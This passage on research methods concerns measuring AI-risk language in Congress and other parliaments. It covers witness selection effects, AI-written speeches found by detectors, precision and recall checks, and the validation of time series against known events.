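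The unadjusted rise is the right figure for what committees heard, and the reweighted fall is better for judging whether people in a given line of work became more alarmed. Reweighting can't correct for changes in who testifies within a witness type, though. "Other" includes civil society and nonprofit groups, so if committees replaced consumer advocates with AI safety campaigners, the rate for "other" would rise without anyone changing their mind. The early shares also probably rest on very few witnesses, so pooling several Congresses would be safer.

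Members respond to the witnesses in front of them, so new witnesses can change what members talk about even if the members' views stay the same. Elections also change the membership, and the simplest control is to repeat the comparison using only members who served in both periods. Selection can also bias comparisons between parties. The online survey that found mostly Democrats among the most worried members, for example, could score only members whose remarks turned up in a web search.

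### Speeches written by AI

Lawmakers' use of AI to write is changing their prose, independently of what they believe. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26% of extensions of remarks, which members submit in writing without delivering them. Also counting partial AI assistance nearly doubled the apparent use in speeches. Adoption was much higher in the House than in the Senate.

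The AI-written texts were wordier, used "we" more than "I", and referred less often to particular bills or other specifics. Decker also had Claude rate the texts for ideology. Within each party, Claude rated the AI-written texts as more socially progressive, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. Decker thinks the AI companies' writing style and members' choices about which remarks to have AI write are more likely causes than members moving left, since substantive bills showed no such shift.

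Each of these differences can distort a word-based measure. A 400-word speech with two risk words has a rate of 5 per thousand words. If a chatbot lengthens the speech to 600 words and the number of risk words stays the same, the rate drops to 3.3. Vaguer prose probably also lowers a dictionary's recall, because phrases like "serious challenges" replace ones like "this could kill us". Since House members use AI more, the distortion could be mistaken for a difference between the chambers.

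AI-written speeches should stay in the data, because a member who submits one has still put their name to it. Researchers should count speeches instead of words, report extensions of remarks separately from floor speeches, and check whether the trend holds without the texts that the detector flags. Decker's data don't include committee hearings, but witnesses' prepared statements may well be changing in the same way.

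These figures are preliminary, and Decker has already withdrawn one result, on staff who take the habit from office to office, after finding a mistake. Decker credits Pangram with trying to have no false positives, which a reader of the post doubted. If the detector caught every AI-written text but wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, the true share of floor speeches would be 2% instead of 3%, while the share for extensions of remarks would fall only from 26% to 25%. Running the detector on speeches from before ChatGPT would show how often it wrongly flags human text, because nearly every flag there must be false.

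Suvanto and colleagues set aside texts from 2021 and most of 2022 to measure false positives in their study of the UK and Swedish parliaments. They found a steady increase in undisclosed AI writing in both parliaments from 2022 on. Recall is a bigger concern, because they trained the detector on AI texts from recent models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and, for the UK only, GPT-5 mini. If it recognises prose from those models better than prose from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, its recall will have risen over the period and made the increase look steeper. The Swedish version was trained without GPT texts, so it may miss more of what Swedish members write with ChatGPT. The increase is believable, but the results don't support ranking the two parliaments by their use of AI.

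### Checking a comparison

The most direct check is to report precision and recall separately for every year, party and chamber being compared. Fifty labelled invocations per group are enough to notice that recall fell from 80% to 50%. But if recall is 80% in one group and 70% in the other, the estimated difference will have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and reducing that to 10 points takes about 140 invocations per group. Two parties, two chambers and three years make 12 groups, which would need about 1,700 labelled invocations. That may be more than the whole corpus contains. Most teams would do better to make fewer comparisons and check those properly.

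To detect changes in the software, a team can keep a fixed set of, say, 500 passages and have each new model version label it before labelling any new hearings. If the new version flags noticeably more or fewer passages than the old one did, the team should relabel the earlier years. Human coders drift as well, so they should relabel part of the set each year without seeing their old answers. The team can't use a fixed set to detect term drift, because its wording never changes. If speakers start calling spam filters "Super Intelligence" after 2025, for example, a set from 2025 won't include that use. The team therefore has to add a fresh sample each year and score it separately.

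A series should also respond to known events. Talk of extinction in Congress ought to rise after the public statement of May 2023, and talk in the UK Parliament ought to rise around the AI Safety Summit that November. The team should list such events before looking at the chart, since almost any bump has some event near it. Listing events that should have no effect also helps. If the series jumps during a bad wildfire season, "catastrophic" is probably matching the wrong hearings.

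Word counts for September 2026 will be hard to interpret. That month, warnings from people inside Anthropic alarmed members of Congress, Sanders and Casar announced their ban, and Kokotajlo testified on the 30th, one day after Trump signed the order. A count of "superintelligence" will probably jump and appear to reflect that alarm, even if most of the new matches come from officials using the new name. Counting "extinction" instead, or looking only at hearings without agency witnesses, would help show how much of the jump was alarm.
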